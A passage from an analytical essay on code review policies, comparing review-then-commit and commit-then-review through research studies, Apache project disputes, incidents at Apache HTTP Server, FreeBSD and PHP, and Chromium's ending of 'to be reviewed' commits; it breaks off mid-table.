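The opposite explanation is plausible too. A reviewer who would have asked for a clearer function name before the commit may not bother afterwards, when a correction means another commit. A reviewer who assumes that an experienced colleague's change is correct may also read it less closely, though the archive doesn't measure how closely anyone read.

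The issue count also includes things that aren't defects, such as questions, or objections that turned out to rest on the reviewer's misunderstanding. It isn't weighted by severity, so two complaints about naming count for more than one warning about lost data. Any change that drew a reply has at least one issue by definition, and the model excludes changes without replies.

The study is therefore a poor guide to how many defects get past review. The researchers did not check which changes later caused trouble for users, so their results can't confirm or refute the Apache glossary's warning about CTR. Testing it would require tracing later bugs back to changes reviewed under each policy, and comparing changes of similar difficulty by developers of similar experience.

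Rigby and colleagues deliberately picked large, mature and successful projects, and say it is unclear whether the results carry over to small or struggling ones. A project that adopted CTR, found that nobody read the commits and then failed would not be in the sample. Some of the findings do seem to apply beyond open source, since Rigby and Bird, in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, found similar patterns of review at Google, Microsoft and AMD.

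### From open lists to assigned reviewers

Instead of broadcasting a change and relying on someone choosing to read it, a project could assign it to particular people. In *Broadcast vs. Unicast Review Technology*, Foundjem, Khomh and Adams studied five Apache projects (Flex, HBase, Hive, Pig and Subversion) that moved patch review from mailing lists to JIRA, a web-based issue tracker, in 2012 and 2013. They call review in JIRA "unicast" because, as they describe it, only the people assigned to a patch see it and comment on it.

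Reviews came before the commit in both periods, so this compares two ways to find a reviewer under RTC. It is still relevant to CTR, because commit notices also go out to a mailing list and rely on the same volunteers.

The team collected just over 1,000 reviews from before the change and just over 1,000 from after it, leaving out the weeks when a project was using both systems. To find patches that caused later bugs, it used a method called SZZ, which starts from a commit that fixes a known bug. SZZ traces each line the fix altered back to the last earlier commit that touched it and treats that commit as the cause of the bug.

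The median patch reviewed on the mailing lists took 20 days from submission to commit, less than half as long as in JIRA. Patches reviewed in JIRA went through more revisions, and a smaller share of them led to later bugs. Neither patch size nor the number of reviewers differed significantly between the two, so neither explains these differences.

The 20 days is not directly comparable with the one or two days for RTC in the earlier archives, because the two studies used different endpoints. Rigby and colleagues measured up to the last comment, while Foundjem and colleagues measured up to the commit and so included any time that a patch waited for a committer after the discussion ended.

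The finding on speed is doubtful because the paper contradicts itself. In the results section, the differences in how long reviews took and in the delay before the first response are both statistically significant. In the discussion section, the difference in how long reviews took is not significant, and the delay differs significantly only for Pig and HBase. The paper's account of later bugs is consistent, with a medium-sized difference in all five projects.

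Even that difference may not come from assigning reviewers. All the JIRA reviews are more recent, and the projects may have changed their habits or improved their tests in the meantime. Foundjem and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a correlation. SZZ sometimes attributes a bug to the wrong change, since the last person to touch a line did not necessarily introduce the bug. JIRA also put the whole history of a change on one page and made it easier to comment on a specific line, which could have improved the reviews by itself.

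The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 35 of the projects' most active reviewers and got 20 complete answers. Reviewers liked JIRA for tracking bugs and planning releases, and had found it easy to switch to. But some missed how the mailing lists had helped new developers learn the structure and style of the code by seeing everyone else's patches.

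## Apache projects that changed or disputed their policy

The projects in Rigby's study had settled on a review policy, but developers elsewhere at Apache have argued about theirs on public mailing lists. Disputes at Geronimo in 2006, Kudu in 2015 and Logging Services in 2025 were mainly about trust and volunteers' time, rather than how many defects each policy lets through.

### Geronimo's three testers

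Apache Geronimo was a server for running Java business applications. In 2006 the project adopted Apache's strict form of review-then-commit, so even a committer's patch needed +1 votes from three colleagues who had applied and tested it.

Hiram Chirino, one of the developers, wrote on his blog about trying to move some modules into Geronimo from ActiveMQ, a related messaging project. Everyone had agreed to the move before he submitted the patch, but twelve days later he still didn't have the votes the new policy required. He wrote that the same commit had taken him ten seconds under the old policy.

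He blamed the size of the server. Nobody knew all of it, so each developer specialised in one part and trusted colleagues with the rest. People who knew nothing about the transaction manager would now have to vote on patches to it, "pretending they understand what's going on". The reviewers Rigby and Storey interviewed could ignore a patch outside their field, but at Geronimo a patch never got in if too many people ignored it.

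The rule also added testing work. If committers write all the patches and each patch needs three votes from colleagues, the average committer has to test three patches for every one they write. Chirino doubted that developers already busy adding missing features would keep that up. He expected development to slow by a factor of at least ten, though this was a guess based on one patch. He conceded that people might eventually benefit from learning other parts of the server.

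That August the project's chair, Ken Coar, proposed a change. Apache Geronimo's *Commit-Then-Review (CTR) Comeback Policy* records what looked like general agreement to abandon RTC (the page has "CTR" here, evidently a slip), with a few details still to discuss. Strict RTC had lost its support within the year. The page was supposed to grow into a full policy but never did, so it gives neither the terms nor the date of the return to CTR.

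### Kudu and the argument from trust

In November 2015 the developers of Kudu, a storage engine for large databases, asked to join the Apache Incubator, where the Foundation prepares new projects. According to their proposal, everyone posted patches to Gerrit, a web-based review tool, which ran a long set of automated tests, and a committer then reviewed each patch before it went in. The developers believed that quality came from "automation, not manual inspection", but they also required review to make sure that changes came with suitable tests and comments.

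Greg Stein voted against admitting Kudu. He called RTC "a poor way to attract new community members" and complained of a lack of trust and of "control issues", which he thought a poor basis for a community. He wanted Kudu to use CTR instead of mandatory Gerrit reviews. Stein had earlier got Subversion's developers to review commits without a rule requiring it.

Stein's point about newcomers is weaker than it looks, because someone who isn't yet a committer needs a review under either policy. RTC can put newcomers off only by the impression it gives, or by offering them less freedom once they have earned commit rights. Kudu's developers argued in their proposal that a standard process made it easier for new people to get patches accepted, since a stranger's patch went through the same steps and tests as a veteran's. Stein's point about control is stronger, because eight of the nine proposed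 committers worked for one company, Cloudera, so an outsider's patch would nearly always need a Cloudera employee's approval. But that would have been true under CTR too, until the project elected some outsiders as committers.

Ralph (2015) also voted against. He wanted Kudu to start with CTR and keep RTC for particular cases, such as changes that required modifying the tests or that added perhaps a thousand lines of code. He argued that developers who insisted on reviewing everything couldn't really believe in quality through automation. That doesn't quite follow, because automated tests check only the behaviour someone has written a test for, and a reviewer can notice that a new function has no test. A 200-line function without tests would have fit neither of Ralph's examples of changes to review.

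One person who voted to admit Kudu thought it unnecessary to force experienced developers into either model: "Let them in as they would like." The voter didn't address the question of trust and treated the policy as the project's own decision. No single voter can veto admission, and Kudu entered the Incubator that December. It became a full Apache project in 2016.

### Log4j after Log4Shell

Apache Logging Services maintains Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021 the discovery of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in Log4j, set off an emergency across the software industry. The following month Volkan Yazıcı, a maintainer, proposed that every change go through a pull request with at least one reviewer and an automated build. A widely used security checklist recommended both, and he found it hard to keep track of what went into the code.

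Gary Gregory objected to RTC for Log4j. He worked under it at his job and thought it fine there, but too slow for a project he worked on in his free time. To him, RTC meant "I don't trust you". He wrote that he trusted everyone on the management committee, and that people build a community by making mistakes, fixing them and reverting commits together.

Carter Kozak (2022) also valued trust and community but drew a different conclusion from them. Asking questions on pull requests taught him things he would not have learned otherwise and kept his understanding of the code up to date. He found changes harder to discuss after they were merged. He thought committing first was quicker for the author but laborious for reviewers. He suggested a one-month trial of requiring one approval on the main release branch.

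Ralph Goers, another maintainer, said colleagues had committed things he wished they hadn't. He was sure that RTC would not have helped, because he had lacked the time to review those commits. This holds only if somebody else would have approved them. If everyone had been as busy as Goers, RTC would have kept out those changes and the good ones too. Goers was willing to accept pull requests that needed a successful build but no approval, since they would be easier to look through than emails. Matt Sicker, who had worked on Log4j since 2013, wanted CTR by default and pull requests for larger changes. He added that reviewing after commit was harder because every commit was producing three notification emails.

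Yazıcı's side prevailed. By June 2025 Log4j had branch protection, which restricts how code can enter a branch, and Piotr Karwasz copied the settings to another of the project's repositories in *Enable branch protection* (2025). That autumn, even maintainers could not push changes directly to either of Log4j's main branches.

### The 2025 poll on CTR

On 27 October 2025, Gregory opened a poll to gauge support for commit-then-review. He wrote that the project had "way too much Byzantine bureaucracy".

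Karwasz, who chairs Logging Services, replied that two recent disputes had little to do with the order of review and commit. Sicker's pull request had waited a long time for a reviewer, and the question was whether he could merge it unreviewed. Gregory's pull request, which added a new method, got reviews quickly, but a reviewer wanted him to extend the change to similar parts of the library. He disagreed, and months went by. The question there was whether an author may overrule a reviewer. CTR would have let Sicker merge his change, but it would not have settled Gregory's case, because a committer with a technical objection could still have vetoed the change after the merge.

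Karwasz wanted the project to keep its policy but change how it handled disagreements. He proposed that developers agree on the scope of a change before arguing over details, merge a small first step with the rest to follow, and move a stalled review to a separate discussion after a fixed number of days. He had also seen a disagreement go wrong under commit-then-review in Commons IO, a library he and Gregory both worked on. Developers merged a change while objections to its design were unresolved. Later commits, made without review as trivial clean-ups, broke the original design, and the developers needed another pull request to repair it.

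In a separate reply to Sicker, Karwasz wrote that he preferred review before merging but would accept either order if someone other than the author reviewed every commit before the next release.

Karwasz also answered the argument from trust. He wrote that he had complete confidence in Sicker, but that even a careful developer's account can be misused through a stolen key or access from another machine. The project had 47 committers, and he had dealt directly with only about 20 of them. Gregory's argument holds only if a commit under a colleague's name comes from that colleague. Trusting the owner of a dormant account doesn't help if a thief pushes code from it. Under RTC a second person has to approve the thief's change, while under CTR somebody has to notice it before the release.

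In January 2026 Sicker told the list that Log4j had once been a place where he could work without waiting days or weeks for a reviewer. Required reviews had made it feel like an extension of his job, and he had found other hobbies. By his count the project was down to about two active maintainers, both of whom insisted on review. He suspected that the formal process had helped drive away the long-standing contributors, most of whom had drifted away a year or two after Log4Shell. They might equally have left because they were worn out by the emergency or had been contributing for ten years. Sicker's own departure is better evidence that required reviews discourage contributors, since he could say why he had lost interest.

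Karwasz had never minded when his pull requests sat open for weeks, and worked on something else in the meantime. He had joined in 2022 and spent much of his time on small inconsistencies between components, which he attributed to years of fast development under CTR.

RTC remained the policy after the poll. In November, the Foundation's board asked one of its directors to follow up with Logging Services about RTC, but the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2025) don't give the reason. In the Apache Software Foundation's log of Log4j's 2.x branch, the latest 100 changes up to June 2026 all have pull request numbers, including a spelling correction Gregory made around the time of the poll. A pull request number doesn't prove that anyone read the change closely. Neither of the two disputed pull requests is among the 100.

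### Commons: review at release time

Many of the same people work on Apache Commons, a collection of small Java libraries under CTR, and the argument moved there within days. Emmanuel Bourg pointed out on the mailing list that a commit is not a release, and that people would review any unreviewed commit when they discussed the release.

Elliotte Rusty Harold thought this unlikely, because usually only the person preparing a Commons release paid attention to it. Piotr Karwasz (2025) agreed, citing Commons Compress 1.26.0. The library had gained two new dependencies (other libraries it needs to run), and only the committer had noticed. Harold commented during the release vote, but the release fixed security vulnerabilities and the others largely dismissed his comments. About six months later, Bourg reverted both additions and received a -1 for it.

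That last vote shows how a missed review can change who has to persuade whom. On the day of the original commit, one justified veto would have been enough to remove the dependencies. After they had been in the code for months and shipped in a release, they were the status quo, and the person who wanted to remove them faced an objection.

Karwasz saw two options. Commons could keep CTR and make sure that someone reviewed every commit, but "there aren't really tools to enforce it". A repository host such as GitHub can refuse to merge a pull request that lacks an approval, but it cannot block a commit that is already in trunk. Commons could protect a separate release branch and require a pull request from trunk before each release. The reviewer would then have to check every change since the last release at once, and Karwasz did not expect that review to be thorough. The other option was to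 use RTC on trunk and review commits in batches, to avoid slowing people down too much.

He also warned that users might force a change in policy. The highest source-code level of SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software against tampering, requires two trusted people to review every change. Organisations aiming for that level may not want to depend on libraries that lack evidence of comparable review.

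Commons developers kept committing directly. The Apache Software Foundation's log for one of the libraries shows that in June 2026 Gregory was still making small commits without pull requests, such as updates to links and version numbers. A few days earlier the library had adopted new security settings that the Apache Software Foundation (2026) was introducing for projects that didn't opt out. In one version the foundation published, the settings stop people deleting a protected branch or overwriting its history, but don't require review. They are compatible with CTR and help it a little, since nobody can quietly erase a commit before a colleague has read it.

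### Official policy and usual practice

The names RTC and CTR can make two projects sound more different than they are. Fluo called its policy RTC but required only one reviewer, and Christopher wasn't certain that the reviewer had to be a committer. He leaned towards having Fluo write its own definition of RTC. Accumulo, another project he worked on, was formally under CTR but encouraged people to get a review first. In both projects, then, one colleague might review an ordinary patch before it was committed. If no one was available to review it, an Accumulo committer could commit it anyway, while a Fluo committer had to wait.

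The search projects Lucene and Solr describe this combination in their jointly drafted *Commit Process Guidelines*. CTR is the official policy, but people review most code before it is committed, so the project "might appear to be RTC". The project avoids that name because it considers the Foundation's conditions for RTC onerous. A committer who gets no response can announce that the change will go in after two days, not counting weekends and common holidays, but this notice is optional.

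The guidelines describe their bar for a review as very low. Someone may approve a change while stating that they did not look at the code. To compensate, the project is strict about whom it makes a committer, and then relies on that person's judgement. Committers needn't wait for a review when they fix typing errors, change documentation or add tests. They should get one before adding a new dependency, the kind of change that was missed at Commons Compress.

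## Defects that passed each kind of review

Apache developers who argued over review policy seldom cited a particular defect, but three incidents from 2021 are documented well enough to trace bad code from commit to removal. Apache's web server shipped a critical flaw in code that needed a vote before release. FreeBSD committed a network driver with one named reviewer and withdrew it more than three months later. Someone pushed a backdoor into PHP without review, and PHP's developers removed it within about a day.

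The statistical evidence comes from projects that normally review before commit. In these projects, a component's later defects were strongly associated with its size and history, and only weakly with how its developers reviewed it.

### Apache HTTP Server 2.4.49

A web server has to turn the address in a request into the location of a file. Suppose it maps addresses beginning with /images/ to one folder. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a request for /images/../../secrets.txt could make the server send a file from outside that folder that its owner never meant to publish. Security researchers call this path traversal. Servers guard against it by first cleaning up the address, which is called path normalization. The clean-up must also handle the code %2e, which can replace a dot in an address.

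In version 2.4.49 of the Apache server, a faulty change to path normalization let attackers reach files outside the mapped folders, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-41773*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The attack worked only on servers without the usual default configuration, which denies access to such files. If the administrator had also enabled CGI scripts (programs that the server runs to answer a request) for those paths, the attacker could run code on the machine. Apache rated the flaw critical in MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773*, the public record on which the NVD entry draws, and attackers exploited it.

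The change affected path normalization, which is part of the server's core code. It needed a backport vote because the exceptions that the Apache HTTP Server Project listed in the months before 2.4.49 did not cover core code. It should therefore have had at least three votes, but this is inferred from the project's rules rather than from a record of the vote.

This part of the server is hard to review from a diff. Akash (2022), in *uri and parsed_uri not truncated for multiple slashes*, reported that a test began failing during an upgrade to version 2.4.52. Yann Ylavic, who works on the server, explained that a new function, ap_normalize_path(), had replaced an older one. The old code had decoded the address through one variable and cleaned it up through another. That worked only because both variables pointed to the same text, which was no longer true in Akash's test. A reviewer of changes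 to this code would have to know about that assumption, which appears in neither the deleted lines nor the new ones.

According to the Apache Software Foundation's release history, version 2.4.49, the first with the flaw, came out on 16 September 2021, and 2.4.50, with an incomplete fix, on 4 October. Version 2.4.51 completed the fix on 7 October, so users who always ran the latest release were exposed for 21 days, and those who were slow to upgrade were exposed for longer.

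The incomplete fix is perhaps the more telling failure, because its reviewers knew what kind of attack to look for and roughly where, while the reviewers of the original change had to think of the attack on their own. In Apache's repository, the commit that appears to be the first fix altered one source file on the branch, so there cannot have been much code to search. But the developers were hurrying to protect users from an attack already under way, which makes it hard to read code patiently.

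The flaw is evidence against both of the project's review policies. Nobody removed it from trunk under commit-then-review, and if the project followed its own rules, reviewers approved it for backport under review-then-commit.

### The WireGuard driver in FreeBSD

WireGuard is a protocol for encrypted connections between computers. Netgate, which sells firewalls based on FreeBSD, sponsored the developer Matt Macy to add it to the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system.

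This code did get a review before commit, and at least some people read it closely. LWN, a Linux and open-source news site, reported that Netgate's director of software engineering, Scott Long, said the work had been open to public review since August 2020. On FreeBSD's review site, one reader found that a command would print the first of several permitted addresses repeatedly, identified the faulty line and suggested a correction. The site marked the change as needing revision on 1 October. Another comment warned that the driver should not expose the user's private key and the accompanying tool should not print it.

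Macy committed the driver to trunk on 29 November. In his commit message, which Hartmann quoted two days later in *svn commit* (2020), he named one reviewer, grehan, and gave a delay of one month before the code would be copied to a stable branch. One named reviewer had approved an entire driver with its own cryptographic code, whereas even a small patch typically had two reviewers under RTC in the archives that Rigby and colleagues studied.

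The driver then stayed in trunk all winter. Jason Donenfeld, who created WireGuard, described on its mailing list how the problems came to light. Two weeks before FreeBSD 13.0 was due, the core developer Kyle Evans wrote to the list about adding WireGuard's command-line tools to FreeBSD. Donenfeld replied that the driver itself needed work. Matt Dunwoodie, whose OpenBSD driver had supplied much of the code, also looked at it.

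Donenfeld's public list of the driver's faults included arbitrary pauses that the developer had added to "fix" race conditions, which are bugs where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and functions that were supposed to check data but always reported success. Evans (2021), in *Re*, went through the list four days later. He confirmed the pauses but found only one such checking function, and it had mostly been removed. The driver had real faults, but Donenfeld's list is not a reliable guide to how many, because he was its fiercest critic.

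The repair also led to a dispute about review. Donenfeld, Dunwoodie and Evans spent about a week on a rewrite, which the *History log of /freebsd/share/man/man4/wg.4* describes as fixing "a number of functional and security issues". Evans committed it on 15 March 2021. When Long (2021), in *if_wg*, objected, Evans answered that he had always intended to merge the work once the group finished its "internal review", which apparently meant review by the people who had written it.

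Evans soon changed his mind and announced on FreeBSD's mailing list that he would remove everything related to WireGuard from trunk, including his own recent commit, and ask for permission to remove it from the 13.0 release branch. He believed the new version was sound but conceded that "it hasn't been through thorough enough review". One user questioned whether it needed to be removed from trunk too, since development is meant to happen there. Evans had gone ahead with the removal by 17 March, according to *Removing WireGuard Support From FreeBSD Base* (Donenfeld, 2021).

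The original driver had been in trunk for 106 days when the rewrite replaced it, and the rewrite was removed from trunk two days later. FreeBSD withdrew the code before release 13.0, so the defects did not reach users through a FreeBSD release. But people who ran the development version had them, and a company that built a product from that version could have passed them on to customers. WireGuard returned to FreeBSD after release 13.1, in a commit that names four reviewers.

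In FreeBSD's case, the reviewers' expertise seems to have mattered more than their number. Several people had read the driver in 2020 and found faults in it, but its worst problems came to light only when two specialists in the protocol studied it, prompted by a chance email about something else. FreeBSD's developers had told Rigby and Storey how hard such specialists were to find.

### The forged commits in PHP

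A large share of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. Until March 2021, the PHP project kept its source code on its own server, git.php.net, where people with permission could push commits directly.

On Sunday 28 March two malicious commits arrived there, one in the name of PHP's founder, Rasmus Lerdorf, and one in the name of Nikita Popov, a leading maintainer. Both had the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo", according to PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021). "[skip-ci]" is a common instruction to skip a project's automated tests. The commits added a backdoor. Anyone who sent the right HTTP header, a line of extra information in a web request, could have run commands on a server using that version of PHP, according to Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* (2021).

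Forging the names took no skill, because Git lets a committer enter any name and email address as the author. The attacker still needed a way to push to the server.

The Cyber Post, a security news site, gives the fullest sequence of events, though it is not a strong source. Popov quickly reverted the commit made in Lerdorf's name. The attacker, posing as Popov, then restored the backdoor by undoing that revert. A third developer removed it again, and Popov announced the attack on the project's mailing list. Wordfence places the announcement late on Sunday night, whereas the text quoted in *PHP’s Git Server Compromised* (2021) says the attack happened "yesterday", but time zones would explain the difference. The exposure window was therefore about a day at most, and probably a few hours.

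TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that neither commit reached production. Anyone who built PHP from source during those hours would have had the backdoor in their build.

This was review after commit in its simplest form. The server accepted the code, and someone then read it and removed it. The Stack, another technology site, credited "a sharp-eyed engineer". But the commits were unusually easy to catch. Code that runs commands from a web request looks very different from a corrected typo, and Popov was well placed to notice a commit in his own name that he hadn't written. Neither clue would have been present if the real Popov had made a careless mistake in a change that did what its message described.

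Compulsory approval might have kept the backdoor out, depending on how the attacker got in. Popov first suspected that the attacker had taken over the server, and so might have switched off any approval rule it enforced. By 7 April he no longer thought so. If the attacker could only push as a committer, a rule requiring approval from a second account would probably have stopped both commits. Karwasz raised the risk of such a push at Logging Services.

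PHP moved its official repository to GitHub and required two-factor login, according to *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks. These measures make it harder to commit as somebody else, but they do not require anyone to review what a genuine committer pushes.

### Why the incidents cannot rank the policies

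The code with no review before commit had the shortest exposure. PHP's backdoor lasted about a day, while Apache's flaw was in use for three weeks and FreeBSD's driver was in trunk for three and a half months.

Those figures mostly reflect how visible each problem was. The supposed author of a forged commit will be suspicious on seeing it. A race condition may occur only once in a million operations, and a path traversal flaw has no effect until someone sends an unusual address. If the attacker had slipped a faulty path check into PHP, or an Apache committer had pushed an obvious backdoor, the order could easily have been reversed.

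These cases also don't show how often review misses defects. Apache's 2.4 branch has thousands of commits, so one bad change that got past a vote could mean that voting misses a tenth of serious flaws or nearly all of them. To tell which, we would need to know how many serious flaws the voters rejected, and a rejected patch rarely gets a vulnerability number. The cases also include only defects that someone found. After the PHP attack, developers searched the repositories for further tampering because there could have been more forged commits than the two they had caught.

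A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Apache case shows that a release can contain a critical flaw even when the rules require votes on both the change and the package. The FreeBSD case shows that a reviewer's name on a commit does not mean that anyone qualified has examined all of it. The PHP case shows that review after commit can catch a serious problem before it reaches users.

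### Review and later defects in Qt and Chrome

McIntosh and colleagues compared many parts of a program to see whether those that had received weaker review had more defects after release. They reported that some measures of review were associated with later defects. Krutauz, Dey, Rigby and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the work with some of the original data and then applied the method to Google's Chrome browser.

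McIntosh's team started with five projects but dropped Android and LibreOffice, where it could not connect enough reviews to bug reports. That left two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building desktop and mobile programs, and one release each of VTK and ITK, two libraries for scientific and medical images. Only 24 ITK components had defects, which Krutauz and colleagues judged too few for a meaningful model, so the useful evidence is about Qt.

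The unit of study was the component, meaning a directory of source files. For each one, the researchers counted the defects that people reported between one release and the next. They then fitted a regression model to predict that number. Some of the predictors had nothing to do with review, such as the component's size, the number of lines changed and the number of authors. Others described the reviews:

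- how many changes only their own author had approved
- how many went in without any discussion
- how many reviews went faster than 200 lines an hour
- how long discussions usually were, and how much experience the reviewers had with the component

If review matters for later defects, a model should predict them noticeably worse without the review measures. Krutauz and colleagues fitted the model with and without those measures. The figures below are adjusted R², the share of the variation in defects that a model accounts for, with a deduction for each extra predictor.

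| Release | With review measures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qt 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Chrome 39 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chrome 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chrome 41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Review measures added at most two percentage points to what a component's size and history already predicted. The review measures that seemed to matter varied between releases. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1, but McIntosh's team had removed them from the Qt 5.0 model because they overlapped too much with other measures. Discussion length mattered in both Qt releases but was insignificant in Chrome. The replicators consulted McIntosh, who did not think review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

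Directories that developers change often collect both more reviews and more defects, which makes the effect of review hard to isolate. In Chrome 39, the chance of a defect after release was 18% for directories with fewer than 10 reviews and 70% for those with 36 or more, but this doesn't mean that reviews cause defects. The same caution applies to figures from Qt 5.0 that appear to favor review. The chance of a defect was 6% where every change had drawn some discussion and 42% where two or more had drawn none, but a directory with hundreds of changes is also far more likely to have two undiscussed ones.

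To separate these influences, Krutauz and colleagues used Bayesian networks, which map how all the measures depend on one another instead of testing each against defects alone. Once the values of the variables directly connected to the outcome are known, the rest add nothing to the prediction. With the data from both projects combined, three variables connected directly to later defects: earlier defects, size, and the number of minor authors (people who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component). Review measures were connected to later defects only through other variables.

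That result varies more between projects than the paper's conclusion suggests. When the researchers pooled only the two Qt releases, changes without discussion were still directly linked to later defects. The evidence against a link is therefore stronger for Chrome than for Qt, the project on which McIntosh's team had based its claim.

Review can still be important if its connection to defects is indirect. If careful review in 2012 prevented ten bugs in a component, a model of the 2013 release would show the benefit as a low number of earlier defects, not as an effect of the review measures. The researchers claim no causal effects and limit their findings to these two projects.

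Neither study can show how RTC and CTR differ, because both projects reviewed changes before merging them. Chrome, for example, generally required a review of every change. With so few unreviewed changes, the data can show how thorough reviews differ from hasty ones but can hardly show what happens without review. The closest cases are changes approved only by their own authors, but these still differ from commits under CTR, which a colleague may read closely the same evening. The models don't measure such later reviews. They also count defects by directory, and each directory contains changes that were reviewed in different ways, so a defect can't be traced to the review in which it was missed.

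## Chromium's "to be reviewed" changes and their end in 2021

Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, required review before commit but had an official exception. For a limited set of changes, committers could name a reviewer, mark the change "TBR", for "to be reviewed", and commit it immediately, leaving the review for later. Chromium ended this form of commit-then-review in March 2021.

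Unlike an Apache commit email, a TBR change had a named reviewer, which should have made the later review more dependable. Chromium's public documents and mailing-list discussions don't show whether it did, because they include no count of TBR changes or of the reviews that followed.

### What the author still owed the reviewer

Many of Chromium's directories contain an OWNERS file, which lists the people qualified to review changes there. Any committer can review a change, but an owner of each directory it touches must also approve it. A change to both the networking code and the settings page may therefore need approval from two owners.

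TBR let the author commit without waiting for the reviewer. Chromium's review policy, *Code Reviews*, stated in the edition included with version 73 of the browser that "TBR does not mean 'no review'". The named reviewer was still supposed to read the change, and the author had to deal with any comments in a follow-up patch. The author also had to enter the reviewer's address in Gerrit, add a line beginning "TBR=" to the description, and tell each reviewer which directories to check.

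Developers used TBR most often for reverts. If a commit stopped the browser from compiling, someone could undo it without first finding an owner. But the revert needed a normal review if the patch was more than a few days old or if undoing it meant resolving awkward conflicts with later work. A developer who restored a reverted patch could use TBR for the parts identical to the original, but not for any new fix.

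Chromium also allowed TBR for documentation, including high-level comments in the code. Policy documents needed a normal review, and so did comments that specified what callers could rely on a function to do.

Mechanical changes were a special case, because somebody was supposed to review them before the commit. Suppose a developer adds a parameter to a function in Chromium's base library, and code in 40 other directories calls that function. An owner of the base library reviews the new function, and the same person or another committer reads the edits to the callers. TBR lets the developer commit the change without waiting for an owner of each of the 40 directories to approve the extra argument. So a TBR label could mean that only the author had read the change, or merely that some owners hadn't approved it.

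Chromium told developers not to use TBR just because a change was urgent or a reviewer was slow, but they evidently used it more freely than the project wanted. In *PSA*, a reminder to the mailing list, Abd-El-Malek (2013) ruled out using TBR for "really simple changes" or because the reviewer was away. James Hawkins replied that most of the TBRs he received as an owner were for changes that their authors considered trivial, and that trivial changes could cause catastrophic bugs too. Dominic Mazzoni wrote that it was extremely frustrating for authors to wait four or five days for an owner to review fewer than ten lines.

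Another developer, Lei Zhang, often found TBR changes that named Zhang as the reviewer but had never triggered an email to Zhang. Unless the named reviewer is notified, naming one is no improvement on sending the change to a mailing list.

### How authors got past the approval checks

Before 2021 a change had to pass two checks, and an author could get around both. Gerrit required at least one approving vote but accepted the author's own. A presubmit script, which ran automatically before the commit, checked for the owners' approvals. If the author had specified TBR ("to be reviewed"), the script printed a notice and skipped that check.

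The project relied on other people noticing any abuse. Gable's *Disallow TBRs to OWNERS files* says that a contributor who repeatedly used TBR to get code into somebody else's directory "would be seen, frowned upon, and inquired into". But a contributor could use TBR once to add their own name to the OWNERS file, and then carry on as an owner. Gable closed this loophole in 2018 by making the script require an owner's approval for any change to an OWNERS file. The quick reverts made by sheriffs, the developers on duty to keep the build working, skipped the presubmit scripts.

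### Two attempts to tidy up TBR

TBR records were unreliable for audits because an author could type any name after "TBR=", whether or not it matched the reviewers listed in Gerrit. *RFC* (Gable, February 2018) proposed that authors list reviewers in the usual place and approve the change themselves. The tools would then identify which reviewers had not yet approved it and record their names in the commit as "To-be-reviewed-by". Gable expected this to save authors work and make audits easier.

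Colin Blundell, who used TBR "pretty frequently", thought it dangerous to give self-approval so much weight, since an author might well approve their own change by accident but would never type "TBR=" by accident. Scott Graham added that developers often confused two votes in Gerrit, one that started a trial run of the tests and one that approved the change. An author who only wanted to run the tests could have bypassed review by mistake. Dirk Pranke wanted the record to show why an author had skipped an approval, since an urgent revert and a documentation update are different cases.

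The discussion also showed that people understood the existing system poorly. Blundell had not known that the upload tool cast an approval vote in his name on his TBR changes. Gable first claimed that every TBR change needed such a vote, then conceded that it was needed only if nobody else had approved the change. Gable took the mix-up as more evidence that the system was confusing, and offered to relabel the buttons. The thread ends without a decision. Later editions of the review policy still told authors to write the TBR line themselves, so the project does not seem to have adopted the new format.

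That November Charette (2018), in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, objected to naming 50 owners every time someone renamed a function in the base library, because whoever made the change spent a long time finding them all and they had almost no say in it. Charette had instead been naming the one owner who had already approved the new function, which was enough to make the script skip its check. Pranke disliked this because the commit would appear to need a later review that nobody intended to do. Chris Hamilton supposed that the history already contained many such "fake" TBRs. The project made Charette's practice official five days after the proposal, though a later edition of Chromium's *Code Reviews* went back to naming the owners of the calling code.

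For this reason, even a full count of TBR lines would not show how many commits went in unreviewed. Charette didn't think Chromium had any tool that counted TBRs or acted on them, except perhaps the presubmit scripts. The mailing list contains only impressions. For example, Blundell used TBR frequently, while Daniel Bratell, a developer at Opera, hoped that most people never used it.

### From an audit to a block

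Chromium planned to end "to be reviewed" changes in two stages. According to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS*, an audit service would start in the last quarter of 2020 and file a bug for every change that went in with only its author's approval. In the first quarter of 2021, Gerrit would start rejecting such changes and enforcing the owners' approvals itself.

The project had a program suited to the first stage. Chromium's *cr-audit-commits* (2021) describes how the program regularly fetches the commits made since its last check, selects those covered by a policy and tests them against a set of rules. A rule might check that a change got a timely approval, or that an automatic revert responded to a genuine test failure. When a commit breaks a rule, the program files a bug or sends an email.

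Such a program produces the list of unreviewed changes that CTR projects usually lack. Chromium wanted its audit only for the transition, but the networking company Tailscale built a bot for ongoing use. The bot, described in Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/tailscale/ToBeReviewedBot*, looks through recently merged pull requests and opens an issue asking for a follow-up review of any that nobody approved. Tailscale designed it to satisfy SOC2, a standard for auditing companies' security controls, while still allowing "to-be-reviewed changes". The issue stays open until someone closes it, but a person still has to act on it.

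Chromium's public notices show that outside contributors rarely bypassed the checks and that Google staff did so more often. The notices don't include the number of bugs filed in the project's audit, which would have been a useful measure of self-approved commits.

Gerrit began enforcing both requirements on 24 March 2021, according to Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS*. A later commit, *Remove TBR from git cl*, removed the TBR options from the upload tool and the code that cast the author's approving vote.

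### What replaced TBR

The project now handles the old uses of TBR in different ways:

| Type of change | While TBR existed | Since March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
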